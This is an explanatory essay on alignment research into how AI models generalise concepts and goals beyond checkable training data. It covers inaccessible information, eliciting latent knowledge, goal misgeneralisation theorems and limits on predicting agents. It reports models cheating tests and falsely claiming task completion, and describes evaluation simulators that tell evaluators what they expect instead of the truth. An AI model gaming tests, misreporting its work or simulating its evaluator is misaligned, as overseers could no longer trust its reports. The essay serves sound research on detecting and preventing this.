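# How AI models generalise concepts and goals from labelled to unlabelled domains

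## Labelled and unlabelled domains

Machine learning produces an AI model by adjusting it until its outputs score well on examples that a person or a program has judged. Generalisation is what the model then does with inputs outside those examples. For a long time, the inputs researchers cared about looked much like the training examples, and they could measure generalisation by marking the model's outputs on new examples. Developers now also want models to do work that nobody can mark reliably, such as answering research questions that experts get wrong or choosing plans whose effects will take years to appear. How a model behaves on such work depends on how it extends what it learnt from work that could be marked. This kind of generalisation has become a central concern of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

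The labelled domain is the set of situations in which an evaluator can tell whether a model's outcome is right and the model can be trained on that judgement. The evaluator may be a person, a program or another model. In the unlabelled domain, no reliable judgement of the outcome is available for training.

### What training and testing establish

A modern model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. In supervised training, a program feeds the network an input, compares the output with the label the evaluator supplied, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for each batch of examples. Language models begin with pre-training, where the label is the next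 piece of an existing text. Reinforcement learning does not need a reference answer. The network makes an attempt, the evaluator scores the result with a reward, and the algorithm makes attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, describes a method for finding a model by searching a broad space of possible models for one that an evaluation procedure ranks highly. His example is a program that tells cats from dogs. Nobody knew how to write one from first principles, but people can easily label photographs of cats and dogs, and those labels can be used to evaluate candidate programs. The method works because recognising a good solution is often easier than designing one. When the evaluator can no longer recognise a good solution, the search still returns a model, but the ranking no longer measures what people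 wanted.

To test whether a model generalises beyond its training examples, researchers hold back some labelled examples and measure the model's performance on them. Let $D$ be the distribution of examples (which inputs occur, and how often), $h$ the model, and $\ell(h,x)$ its loss on an example $x$. Training aims at a low expected loss, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)]$. Learning theory shows that the average loss on the held-out examples estimates this expected loss well if those examples are independent draws from $D$.

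Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that the guarantee covers only this loss and this distribution. They give the example of a cow detector trained and tested on pictures of cows in grassy fields. The detector may rely on the grass, in which case it would score very well on the held-out pictures, which also contain grass, but miss a cow standing on sand. More pictures from the same fields would make the performance estimate more precise, but no more relevant to cows on sand.

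A model can also have a good average score and still fail badly on rare cases within the distribution. Suppose a developer trains a self-driving system to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts slightly better than model B how people drift left or right on a wide road, but does much worse when a rare hazard appears. Because wide roads are common and hazards are rare, A can get the better average score despite being catastrophically less safe.

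Researchers could hold back whole kinds of situation from training, as well as single examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua formalise this idea. They express the developer's intention as a large family of requirements, each with its own loss, data and pass mark, and estimate how much worse a model does across the family than on the requirements it met in training. By the formula they prove, their simplest method needs about 3,500 fresh requirements and 70,000 fresh examples to estimate that gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, when losses run from 0 to 1. A second estimator needs fewer examples. Both estimators assume that somebody can draw the fresh requirements and score the model on them, so the method can test a model across the labelled domain but not beyond it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open the question of when learning will carry over to unseen requirements.

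### The problem as Hebbar and Hubinger state it

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) write in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* that a major issue in alignment is how a model will generalise from the domain where people can label outcomes to the domain where they cannot. They use a factory and a question answerer as examples.

In the factory case, developers train AI systems to automate production. At first the systems can do only simple tasks, and the developers can judge the results. As the systems become more intelligent, they eventually become able to build a robot army, build nanotechnology, or hack the internet to get more computing power. No training example covered such actions. The systems learned some goal from the simple tasks, and the question is what they would do to pursue it with so many more options.

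In the other case, developers train a model to answer questions. Hebbar and Hubinger suppose that the developers have a "magic" method for looking inside the model and confirming that it honestly answers according to its current picture of the world. The method works only while the model stays below a certain level of intelligence. Above that level, the developers can no longer check the model's honesty, and the internal structure that made it honest may not survive as it gets smarter. Hebbar and Hubinger avoid the word "goal" for this example because the worry arises whether or not the model pursues anything. They think that high path dependence, meaning that the details and order of training strongly shape the final model, would help honesty persist.

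In both examples, the model leaves the labelled domain because the model itself grows, and its surroundings need not change. The factory is the same, and the questions can be too. A developer who has tested a system thoroughly in its intended setting may therefore still have tested the wrong thing.

### Why an outcome can lack a label

Some tasks are clearly in the labelled domain. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker can determine whether the model succeeded. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat this as the exceptional case in which the criterion and the desired outcome coincide. Programming is close to this case. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) attributes the ease of training in such fields to fast, cheap approximate verification, because a computer can run unit tests or a mathematical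 solver on every attempt. Elsewhere developers must pay human experts or use a large language model as judge, which is slow and expensive. Such tasks are still in the labelled domain if the resulting labels are correct.

A vague concept can still be labelled reliably. Nobody can state exactly what makes a picture contain a bus, but people easily judge whether one does. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, to fuzzy, where clear criteria are missing. Labels become unreliable on what the paper calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where human judgement is also systematically wrong. A reliable label can be missing for several distinct reasons, which call for different remedies.

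Sometimes the evaluator cannot tell whether an output is correct. A model asked to speed up a program may return code that is fast and passes every supplied test but contains a subtle bug on an input that nobody tried. The evaluator still labels the code "correct", so training reinforces the mistake. Evaluators can make such mistakes even when they are confident and agree with one another. As Bowkis and colleagues recall, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. An examiner of that period would have marked down a student who denied it. Better tests and examiners can shrink this part of the unlabelled domain.

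A label can also come too late. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, an explanatory post written under Hubinger's mentorship, mentions a model that makes long-term hurricane forecasts. Each forecast has a definite right answer, but it arrives long after the developers want to train on it or act on it. Old weather records can substitute for the missing labels to the extent that future weather resembles past weather.

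Some labels can only be obtained by taking an action that may be irreversible. For example, whether a very capable AI system would cause serious harm if it had the opportunity is a question of fact, but testing it directly means giving the system that opportunity. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that researchers have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone must then judge how far results on the stand-in apply to the real case, and that judgement is itself hard to check.

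In the factory example, developers at first have no behaviour to judge, because the model cannot yet take the action. A model that cannot design nanotechnology has had no chance to decline to use it. Developers can ask the model what it would do, but they can then grade only its written answer. That answer is some evidence of how the model will act later, but weaker evidence than the action itself.

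Finally, a question may have no agreed answer. Experts who read the same research paper can reasonably disagree about its implications, and more evidence may not resolve the disagreement. A developer can still use one expert's verdict as the training label, but this teaches the model that expert's opinion. The buggy program is wrong whether or not anyone notices, but for these questions it is unclear what correct generalisation would mean.

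### Accessible and inaccessible information

In 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the same boundary in terms of the information a model has. Suppose a model predicts very well what Alice will say next. Its developers can check each prediction against what she then says, and train on the result. To predict so well, the model may have formed a detailed representation of Alice's thoughts. But if the developers ask it what Alice is thinking, they have nothing to check the answer against. Christiano calls what Alice will say accessible information and what she is thinking inaccessible information.

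Flint reproduces Christiano's list of other contrasts. The contents of a person's financial statement are accessible, but how much money the person really has may not be. It is easier to check whether a machine breaks tomorrow than whether a component has hidden damage, and easier to check whether an argument convinces people than whether it is correct. People care about the less accessible item, and the accessible one is usually a sign of it.

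Flint also offers a thought experiment about a society that has machine learning but has never discovered Newton's mechanics. It trains a model on the observed positions of the planets, and the model predicts them accurately many days ahead. Flint argues that the model has presumably found the law of gravity in some sense, since that is the most compact way to predict so well. The society wants the model to explain the law in words, but nobody there knows the law, so nobody can reward the right explanation. They can reward short, plausible explanations, but would then get a model that is good at sounding plausible. A model that gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct is called an evaluation simulator. A commenter on Flint's reply doubted that the model must have found the law, since ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky without Newton and the model might do the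 same. The objection is fair, and it adds to the society's problem, because good predictions don't show whether the model contains a law to extract.

Christiano defined a fact as accessible if it can be reached by either of two routes. The first is that someone can check it directly with the help of other accessible facts. The second is transfer, where the simplest model that supplies some accessible information also supplies this further fact. The accessible facts are the smallest set that contains every fact either route can reach from the set's own members. His example of transfer is a model trained to predict the next minute, hour or day. If the simplest way to do that were a fully accurate physical simulation, the same simulation might also predict a month or a year ahead. Christiano called this kind of transfer dicey and said he did not know whether long-term predictions are accessible.

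Hubinger objected in the comments that the simplest model that answers the checkable questions might mislead people on the rest, so he questioned whether its further output should count as accessible. Christiano replied that he meant correct transfer only. A model that goes from checkable questions to stating a weight for Neptune makes the weight accessible only if it states the right weight, or at least gives real evidence about it. Hubinger accepted the clarification but argued that, without some independent reason to trust the transfer, people in practice cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They have to treat all of them as suspect, so even the correct ones are in a sense inaccessible.

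Christiano's definition concerns what training would actually produce, while Hubinger's objection concerns what anyone would be justified in believing about the result. Hubinger's question is the one that matters when deciding whether to rely on a model, so a correct answer that nobody can confirm belongs in the unlabelled domain. *Introduction to inaccessible information* likewise says that people may be unable to tell a true explanation from a convincing one when they can neither check the explanation directly nor build a trusted model to check the original model. A trusted short-term weather forecaster might be extrapolated to test the hurricane model, but its short-term accuracy alone would not justify trusting the extrapolated forecasts.

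### Concepts, goals and capabilities

Concepts, goals and capabilities can each carry over well or badly from the labelled domain. Concept generalisation is the way a model applies a learnt distinction to new cases. The cow detector has learnt some distinction between cow and no cow, and how it classifies a cow on sand shows which one. For the question answerer, the relevant distinction is between true and false. Goal generalisation concerns what a model's behaviour aims at in situations unlike those of its training, as when the factory systems have new options. Capability generalisation is how well a model can still plan, predict and get things done in such situations.

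An AI system's competence and its intended goal do not always carry over together from labelled to unlabelled domains. If a factory system's competence fails to carry over, the production line will probably stall, and the owners will notice. If its competence carries over but the intended goal does not, the system will skilfully pursue something else. Alignment researchers worry most about this second outcome, and some expect it because they think capabilities generalise better than alignment does.

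### Why the boundary matters, and how it moves

Developers could in principle use their models only for questions that somebody can check. Christiano doubts that they will. He imagines a company that makes every decision by comparing easily measured results. It would sacrifice whatever it could not measure, such as the maintainability of its code and the goodwill of its customers. An organisation that let AI systems weigh considerations nobody can check would outcompete it, so competition creates pressure to rely on models in the unlabelled domain.

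Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, also argues that the main difficulty lies where people cannot check what models do. Half of alignment, he says, is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, which is hard because there is no way to obtain ground truth. The other half is making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that people can be confident of good behaviour in situations they cannot check. He judged most large language models of the time to be pretty well aligned, and thought that people could still understand what they were doing by reviewing it directly. He worried that this success depended on being able to check the models' work, and so was little evidence of how models would behave once people could not.

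Evidence from 2026 is consistent with that description but does not prove it. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These failures are in the labelled domain because the researchers knew the tasks were impossible, so they knew that any claim of success was false. They consider many current errors relatively easy to catch and expect that to change as the tasks get harder to verify.

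The difference between labelled and unlabelled domains is a matter of degree, and the line between them shifts in both directions. Christiano treats checkability as graded, but for simplicity asks only whether anyone can test a thing even once during training. A new proof checker moves work into the labelled domain. Scalable oversight, the attempt to let people supervise systems beyond their unaided judgement, may do the same, for example by splitting a task into parts that are easier to judge. But as models become more capable, their outputs become more complex, and evaluators may no longer be able to follow them. Hubinger sees some hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, because he knows of no fundamental reason why inspecting a model's internals must get harder with scale, as judging its behaviour does.

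Developers have to rely on generalisation for tasks that remain unlabelled. Bowkis and colleagues note that developers must predict performance on these tasks because nobody can measure it. Methods for steering models on such tasks already exist. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of these methods against three realistic difficulties, and none performed reliably well on all three.

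## Why correct labels do not settle behaviour beyond them

Even a perfect set of labels for the tasks developers can judge is consistent with many different behaviours on the tasks they cannot, so collecting more and better labels does not settle what a model will do there. Suppose each input consists of ten yes/no features, such as whether an email contains each of ten words, and a model must answer yes or no. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible inputs, so if an evaluator labels 1,000 of them correctly, 24 remain unlabelled. A model that matches every label can still answer each of those 24 either way, so $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, different ways of answering fit the labels. On any one of the 24 inputs, half of them answer yes and half answer no.

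The labels in this example cover almost 98% of the inputs, far more than usual. In *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*, Domingos considers a case with 100 yes/no features and a million labelled examples, where the labels cover less than one input in a trillion trillion. Without further information, nobody can do better than flip a coin on the rest. Domingos traces this point to the philosopher David Hume. The "no free lunch" theorems later made it precise by showing that no learning method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible functions.

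Machine learning nevertheless works, because the functions people want to learn are not a random sample of all possible functions. Domingos notes that very general assumptions, such as that similar inputs tend to have similar labels, are often enough to do very well. A model's success on a new input therefore depends on both the labels, which exclude every function that doesn't fit them, and the learning method's own assumptions, called its inductive bias, which determine which of the remaining functions the model learns. An inductive bias that leads to correct answers where people can check them may not do so elsewhere.

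Having 16.8 million possible functions matters in practice because real training does not always find the same one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, using production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They repeated training while varying only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that controls the random parts of training. The resulting models did equally well on held-out examples but differed on stress tests, which probe behaviour that held-out examples do not cover. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out scores.

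They distinguish this from cases where the training data reward the wrong feature. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink did help predict the label, so any model with the best score would have used it, and retraining would have reproduced the flaw. When a procedure is underspecified, a model with the right structure may also get the best score, but the score doesn't ensure that training returns that model.

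### Describing the problem with a causal diagram

The count gives equal weight to every function that fits the labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment about an AI guarding a diamond in a vault to describe two that matter especially for models that answer questions. The honest reporter (called the "direct translator" in the paper) answers with what it believes, including where nobody can check. The evaluation simulator (called the "human simulator") gives the answer the evaluator would accept, as in the example of the planets. If the training labels contain no mistakes, both get exactly the same loss. Christiano and colleagues said it was not obvious which one gradient descent would find.

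*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this informal argument into definitions and theorems. It uses causal influence diagrams, which show what depends on what. A circle stands for a fact about the world, a square for a decision by the model, and a diamond for the score that training is meant to raise. An arrow means one item directly affects another. Arrows into the square show what information the model has when it decides.

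The running example is a model that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Each measurement has an arrow into the model's answer. Sunshine has arrows into the measurements because it affects them, but it has no arrow into the answer because no instrument records it. It also has no arrow into the score, because the developers have no record of sunshine to grade answers against.

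A variable is observable for someone who has direct access to its value when making a decision, and latent for anyone who doesn't. Neptune, for example, was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but observable for Johann Galle when he saw it through a telescope in 1846. A model can also extract more information than its developers from the same data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser scans to a human operator. The operator receives every point but can't interpret them, while the drone may infer the shapes of nearby objects quite well. The training score can depend only on what the developers observe, so what matters for training is which variables are latent for them.

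The diagrams also represent changes of situation, called distributional shifts. A shift replaces the probabilities of some variables and leaves the other causal relations alone, as when the weather reports start to come from a hotter country. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that gives a policy, or way of answering, for every possible shift. The agent is robustly capable if its policy is the best one under every shift. Suppose the weather model learns that its wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind", and that people will check its answers against another station. A robustly capable agent would stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. No real model adapts perfectly to every shift, but the idealisation rules out failures of competence, so any remaining failure must come from the agent's goal.

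### Honesty and truthfulness

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts. It is honest if it gives the value that the model itself considers most probable. If $Y$ is the variable in question and $o$ is what the model observes, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible value } \hat y,$$

where $\Pr_A$ stands for the probabilities in the model's own picture of the world. "Belief" here means no more than these probabilities. A model that gives sunshine a probability of 60% and answers "sunny" is honest even if it turns out to be raining.

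Friedl and colleagues use football referees to illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats a call that happens to be wrong. He is honest but not truthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but his mistake comes from a false belief.

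Greater capability can close this gap. Friedl and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that if a model's observations are enough to determine the answer, then above some level of capability its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Their proof relies on Richens and Everitt's earlier result that an agent which adapts well enough to shifts in its environment must have learnt an accurate causal model of it. The theorem holds for almost all environments with one decision and one score, provided that the best policy depends on the probabilities of the surrounding facts and the decision does not influence the other variables that determine the score.

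This seems to give developers a practical method. They cannot see a model's beliefs, but they can check facts in the labelled domain and reward true answers. A model then gets the most reward by giving its best guess, even if the guess is sometimes wrong.

Economists use the same principle. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. But the auctioneer takes the bidders' goals as given and has to hand over the item each time. Training is supposed to shape a model's goal, and the model's honesty has to carry over to deployment, where it usually gets no reward for honest answers.

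### Two goals with the same training score

Friedl and colleagues define three notions to describe how behaviour learned from correct labels can fail to carry over to unlabelled situations. Let $S$ be the set of situations available in training, $U$ the training objective and $\tilde U$ some other goal.

- There is *goal-environment ambiguity* between $U$ and $\tilde U$ if, in every situation in $S$, exactly the same policies are best for both. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are ambiguous while every training level has its coin at the right-hand end.
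- $\tilde U$ *substantially diverges* from $U$ if there is some situation where every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$.
- An agent shows *goal misgeneralisation* if it is optimal by $U$ throughout $S$, but in new situations is optimal for some other $\tilde U$ and does very badly by $U$.

A failure of competence, in training or somewhere new, does not meet the last definition.

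Lemma 1 gives two conditions that together imply that a training strategy may output an agent that misgeneralises. The first is that the strategy may output any agent that is robustly capable on $S$ by the training objective $U$. The second is that the training situations are ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent goal $\tilde U$.

To prove this, take an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ in every situation. Because of the ambiguity, it is also optimal for $U$ in every training situation, so it is one of the agents the strategy may output. Because of the divergence, it does very badly by $U$ in some other situation. The proof is short because it relies heavily on the assumption about the training strategy. Beyond that assumption, the lemma shows that such an agent exists and is optimal for $U$ throughout training.

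### An evaluator who is right in training

To apply the lemma to honesty, Friedl and colleagues add the evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator forms a best guess from what it can observe, then gives the model 1 point if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

Theorem 5.2 assumes that this is the training objective, that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but does make mistakes in some situation outside them, and that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training. Under these assumptions, training may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The goals "give the most probable true answer" and "match the evaluator" lead to the same answers as long as the evaluator is right, so the training situations are ambiguous between them. The two goals lead to different answers where the evaluator errs, and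 the result then follows from Lemma 1.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether pieces of code are correct. The numbers here are invented for illustration. An engineer labels 1,000 snippets, 600 as correct and 400 as faulty, and is right every time. The model then sees 100 new snippets, each with a bug too subtle for the engineer, who would label all 100 correct. Suppose the model can detect these bugs.

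| Points scored | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training snippets, by the engineer's labels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 subtle bugs, by the truth | 100 | 0 |
| 100 subtle bugs, by the engineer's judgement | 0 | 100 |

The developers could hold back 200 of the original snippets for testing, but both models would get all 200 right. Testing on ten thousand more snippets that the engineer can judge would not distinguish the models either. If the developers continued training on the 100 new snippets using the engineer's judgement, they would penalise every honest answer.

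A correct label for even one subtle bug, perhaps from a crash that exposed it, would count against the model that simulates this engineer. But the engineer and the crash reports together make a better evaluator, which a model could simulate instead. The theorem applies to that evaluator too, as long as it still makes some mistakes.

A weaker model that could not detect the subtle bugs would also call all 100 snippets correct, but it would be honestly mistaken. So even someone who later learnt about the bugs could not tell from these answers alone whether a model had simulated the engineer or missed the bugs itself.

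### An evaluator who makes predictable mistakes

In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator is perfect during training, and the bad result is possible but not guaranteed. Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes "learnable mistakes" during training. A mistake is learnable if the best available guess about what the evaluator will say differs from the best available guess about the truth. If the evaluator makes such mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. Theorem 5.1 has the same restrictions on the environment as the result linking honesty to truthfulness.

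Correct labels do not determine how a model behaves beyond them, because the score rewards agreement with the evaluator. A robustly capable agent has an accurate picture of the world, so it can predict both the truth and any mistake the evaluator will make. When the evaluator is wrong, the highest-scoring policy is to repeat the mistake.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of the 1,000 training snippets contain an error in handling time zones, and the engineer overlooks it in 40 of them. A model that calls all 50 faulty gets 10 points on them, and a model that calls them all correct gets 40. If the engineer instead mislabelled 40 of the 1,000 snippets at random, a true answer would still have a 96% chance of matching the label on each snippet, and answering truthfully would still earn the highest expected score. Christiano and colleagues had already warned that any human mistake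 would favour the simulator, since it copies the mistake. The theorem shows that the danger comes from mistakes a model can learn to predict.

The evaluation simulator does what the training score rewards. It counts as misgeneralising only because the developers wanted the truth. Christiano and colleagues similarly call simulation "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since a person produced the labels by judging what they saw.

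### How much the impossibility result shows

Theorem 5.2 does not establish how likely training is to produce the evaluation simulator. Similarly, 16.8 million functions can fit a set of labels without being equally likely to result from training. The honest reporter and the simulator are both candidates, but they need not be equally likely, and training might produce the honest reporter almost every time or almost never.

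The result also depends heavily on the word "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. This definition is partly about the developers' knowledge, so the theorem doesn't apply to someone with good grounds for thinking that training favours honest reporters. The paper's abstract sounds broader, because it states that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But stochastic gradient descent can receive feedback only on behaviour and still favour some networks over others that fit equally well. The proof doesn't rule out that it reliably favours the honest ones.

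The size of the harm is also uncertain. Friedl and colleagues set no threshold for "very suboptimal". If subtle bugs appeared in 1% of the code that a deployed model reviewed, the simulator could still be right 99% of the time. That error rate might be acceptable for a website's code but disastrous for an aircraft's.

Some of the paper's assumptions make the result more worrying, because they favour honesty and still do not guarantee it. The developers and the model share the same set of variables, every question refers clearly to one of them, and the evaluator reasons from a correct picture of the world. If a model used concepts that people lack, even defining an honest answer to some questions would be hard. The assumption of robust capability, by contrast, leaves out the limited capacity of real networks. Simulating an engineer's judgement might be harder or easier for them than judging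 the code, and that difference may well decide the outcome.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that change their behaviour in response to signs that they are being evaluated. Under its assumptions, a finite set of tests may not single out one hypothesis about whether such a model is aligned. One stated assumption is that the possible hypotheses include some that agree on every test but differ elsewhere. This is true by construction in the example with ten features. It is very plausible for large networks, and the diverging models that D'Amour and colleagues trained support it. But that doesn't mean training can easily produce any particular pair, such as an honest reporter and a simulator of the same evaluator.

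### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Theorem 5.2 concerns uncertainty about an agent's goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that prediction can fail even when an observer knows the goal. The paper assumes that the agent always chooses the decision it expects to serve that goal best, and that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in its training environment. The observer can see all the decisions and their results in that environment, but not the agent's internal model of the world.

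One example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The result also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which can be at level 0 or level 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe a patient's type. Two of the types have blood pressure at level 1. In the training environment, treatment 1 gives a good result for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1.

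Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that reproduce all the training frequencies exactly. In one, with blood pressure fixed at level 1, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The AI would choose opposite treatments depending on which model it had learnt, and we cannot tell which from its past behaviour. The models can disagree because three of the five types of patient never had level 1 in training, so there are no data on how they would respond at that level.

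An observer can rule out treatment 0 only if treatment 1 comes out better under every world model that fits the data. The least favourable model for treatment 1 assumes that every patient not seen at level 1 would do badly on treatment 1 and well on treatment 0. Write $Z$ for blood pressure and $Y=1$ for a good result, and let the subscript on $P$ show the treatment. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 is then

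$$P_1(Z{=}1,\,Y{=}1)+P_0(Z{=}1,\,Y{=}0)-1.$$

In the example this is $0.4+0.2-1=-0.4$, which is negative, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The corresponding figure for treatment 0 is $-0.8$, so the observer can't rule out treatment 1 either. Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this test and shows that it is exact, meaning that whenever it fails to exclude a decision, some world model that fits the behaviour would make that decision preferred.

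The formula also shows when an observer can predict the AI's choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of training patients had level 1, that 85% of all patients both had level 1 and did well on treatment 1, and that 30% both had level 1 and did badly on treatment 0. The smallest advantage is $0.85+0.30-1=0.15$, so the observer knows that the AI will not choose treatment 0. If the treatment does not change blood pressure, neither probability in the formula can exceed the share of patients at level 1. In this simple case, then, an observer can rule out a treatment only if the "new" situation made up more than half of the training cases.

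Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range of world models it could have. Information about the new environment can also help, but not always enough. If the observer knows only that 90% of the new patients have level 1, instead of 40%, the guaranteed lower limits are $-0.55$ for treatment 1 and $-1$ for treatment 0, and both choices remain possible. Theorem 3 covers the worst case, in which the agent learns that certain parts of the environment have changed, but how they changed is completely unspecified. The observer then cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data. Hebbar and Hubinger's factory systems, which gain options that no training example covered, seem closer to this case than to the second drug with its known effect.

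Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction even harder. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that pursues its own notion of health instead of the measured result. They assume that when the measured result is good, the AI's notion agrees at least 90% of the time. The lower limit then falls from $-0.4$ to $-0.64$ for treatment 1 and from $-0.8$ to $-0.82$ for treatment 0. With no assumption about how the AI's notion relates to the measured result, both limits fall to $-1$, so the observed behaviour rules out nothing.

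### Inductive bias and feedback on internals

The impossibility theorem leaves developers two ways to get an honest reporter. They can either make training favour honesty among models that score equally well or base their feedback on something other than the model's answers.

Making training favour honesty means finding or creating a suitable inductive bias. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would be enough. A model that predicts events well already represents what is happening, so the most natural way for it to answer may be to translate that representation into words. They also described conditions in which this training could fail to produce honesty. A general preference for simpler functions might help or hurt, depending on whether honesty or simulation is simpler for the network.

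D'Amour and colleagues recommend constraining training towards biases that suit the application. Their findings suggest that this need not reduce held-out performance, as one would expect when many models tie for the best score. But their stress tests, like the fresh requirements of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, work only in the labelled domain. Outside it, developers would need another reason to believe that a bias works, such as a good understanding of the training process or experiments on questions whose answers they deliberately kept out of training.

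Feedback on a model's internals could distinguish between models that give the same answers. The honest reporter and the simulator agree on all 1,000 of the engineer's snippets but reach their answers differently. If developers could read a model's beliefs from the activity inside its network, they could reward it for giving answers that match those beliefs. Friedl and colleagues suggest this kind of interpretability feedback as future work.

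*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites some evidence that a model's internal activity contains information about whether statements are true. Burns and colleagues found in 2022 that certain directions in a network's internal activity recover truth-related information without direct supervision of those internal states. Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that signals in a network's hidden states can predict whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. These findings make it credible that developers could read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, but they do not show that the readings stay accurate on questions nobody can check. Developers also have to decide which signal represents the model's belief. If they choose one because it matches the engineer's 1,000 correct labels, they could instead pick a signal for "the engineer would call this correct", which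 matches those labels equally well.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection to reading goals from a network, arguing that attempts to find goals in either behaviour or internal states assume that researchers can list the possible goals and specify them well enough to test for. It concludes that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because any such measure reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. The objection seems stronger for goals than for beliefs about particular facts. Researchers can plant a bug in code and check whether an internal signal responds to it, but there may be no comparably clear way to plant a goal and know that they have succeeded.

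## How a model learns to answer questions nobody can check

Of all concepts, truth is the one developers would gain most from a model generalising correctly. If a model answered honestly even where nobody could check, they could ask it about anything they cannot check, including the effects of its own plans. But a list of right and wrong answers may teach some other concept. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives an example from language models of the GPT-3 era. When someone asks what happens if you break a mirror, a less advanced model answers that the mirror is broken, and a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. The more advanced model may well contain the information that this is a superstition, and might say so if asked directly. But its training rewarded likely continuations of text, and texts about broken mirrors often mention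 bad luck.

Developers could mark the bad-luck answer wrong and "nothing, that is only a superstition" right, and do the same for other superstitions. The model might then also dismiss the danger of sticking a fork in an electrical socket. Adding questions about electric shocks to the training set would fix that, but the model might still have learnt to give whatever answer would get the most votes on a question-and-answer website. Each new example excludes some wrong concepts, but as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, no example excludes "what the evaluator would call true". Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers this case.

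### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The diamond vault in the 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. Its owners can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so they train an AI to do it.

The core of this AI is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted videos look good, a model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions whose video the model predicts people will like. Some of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief leave with the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. Both lead to the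 same video, so the search rates them equally.

The owners could install more cameras and point them at one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every sensor. They would rather use information the predictor has already computed. If the predictor correctly predicts that a camera will keep showing a diamond because a thief has tampered with the camera, its computation must reflect the tampering somewhere, and in that sense the predictor "knows" about the theft.

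To extract this latent knowledge, the developers attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers train it on scenes where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, so people can label every answer. They hope to then rely on it in scenes that nobody understands.

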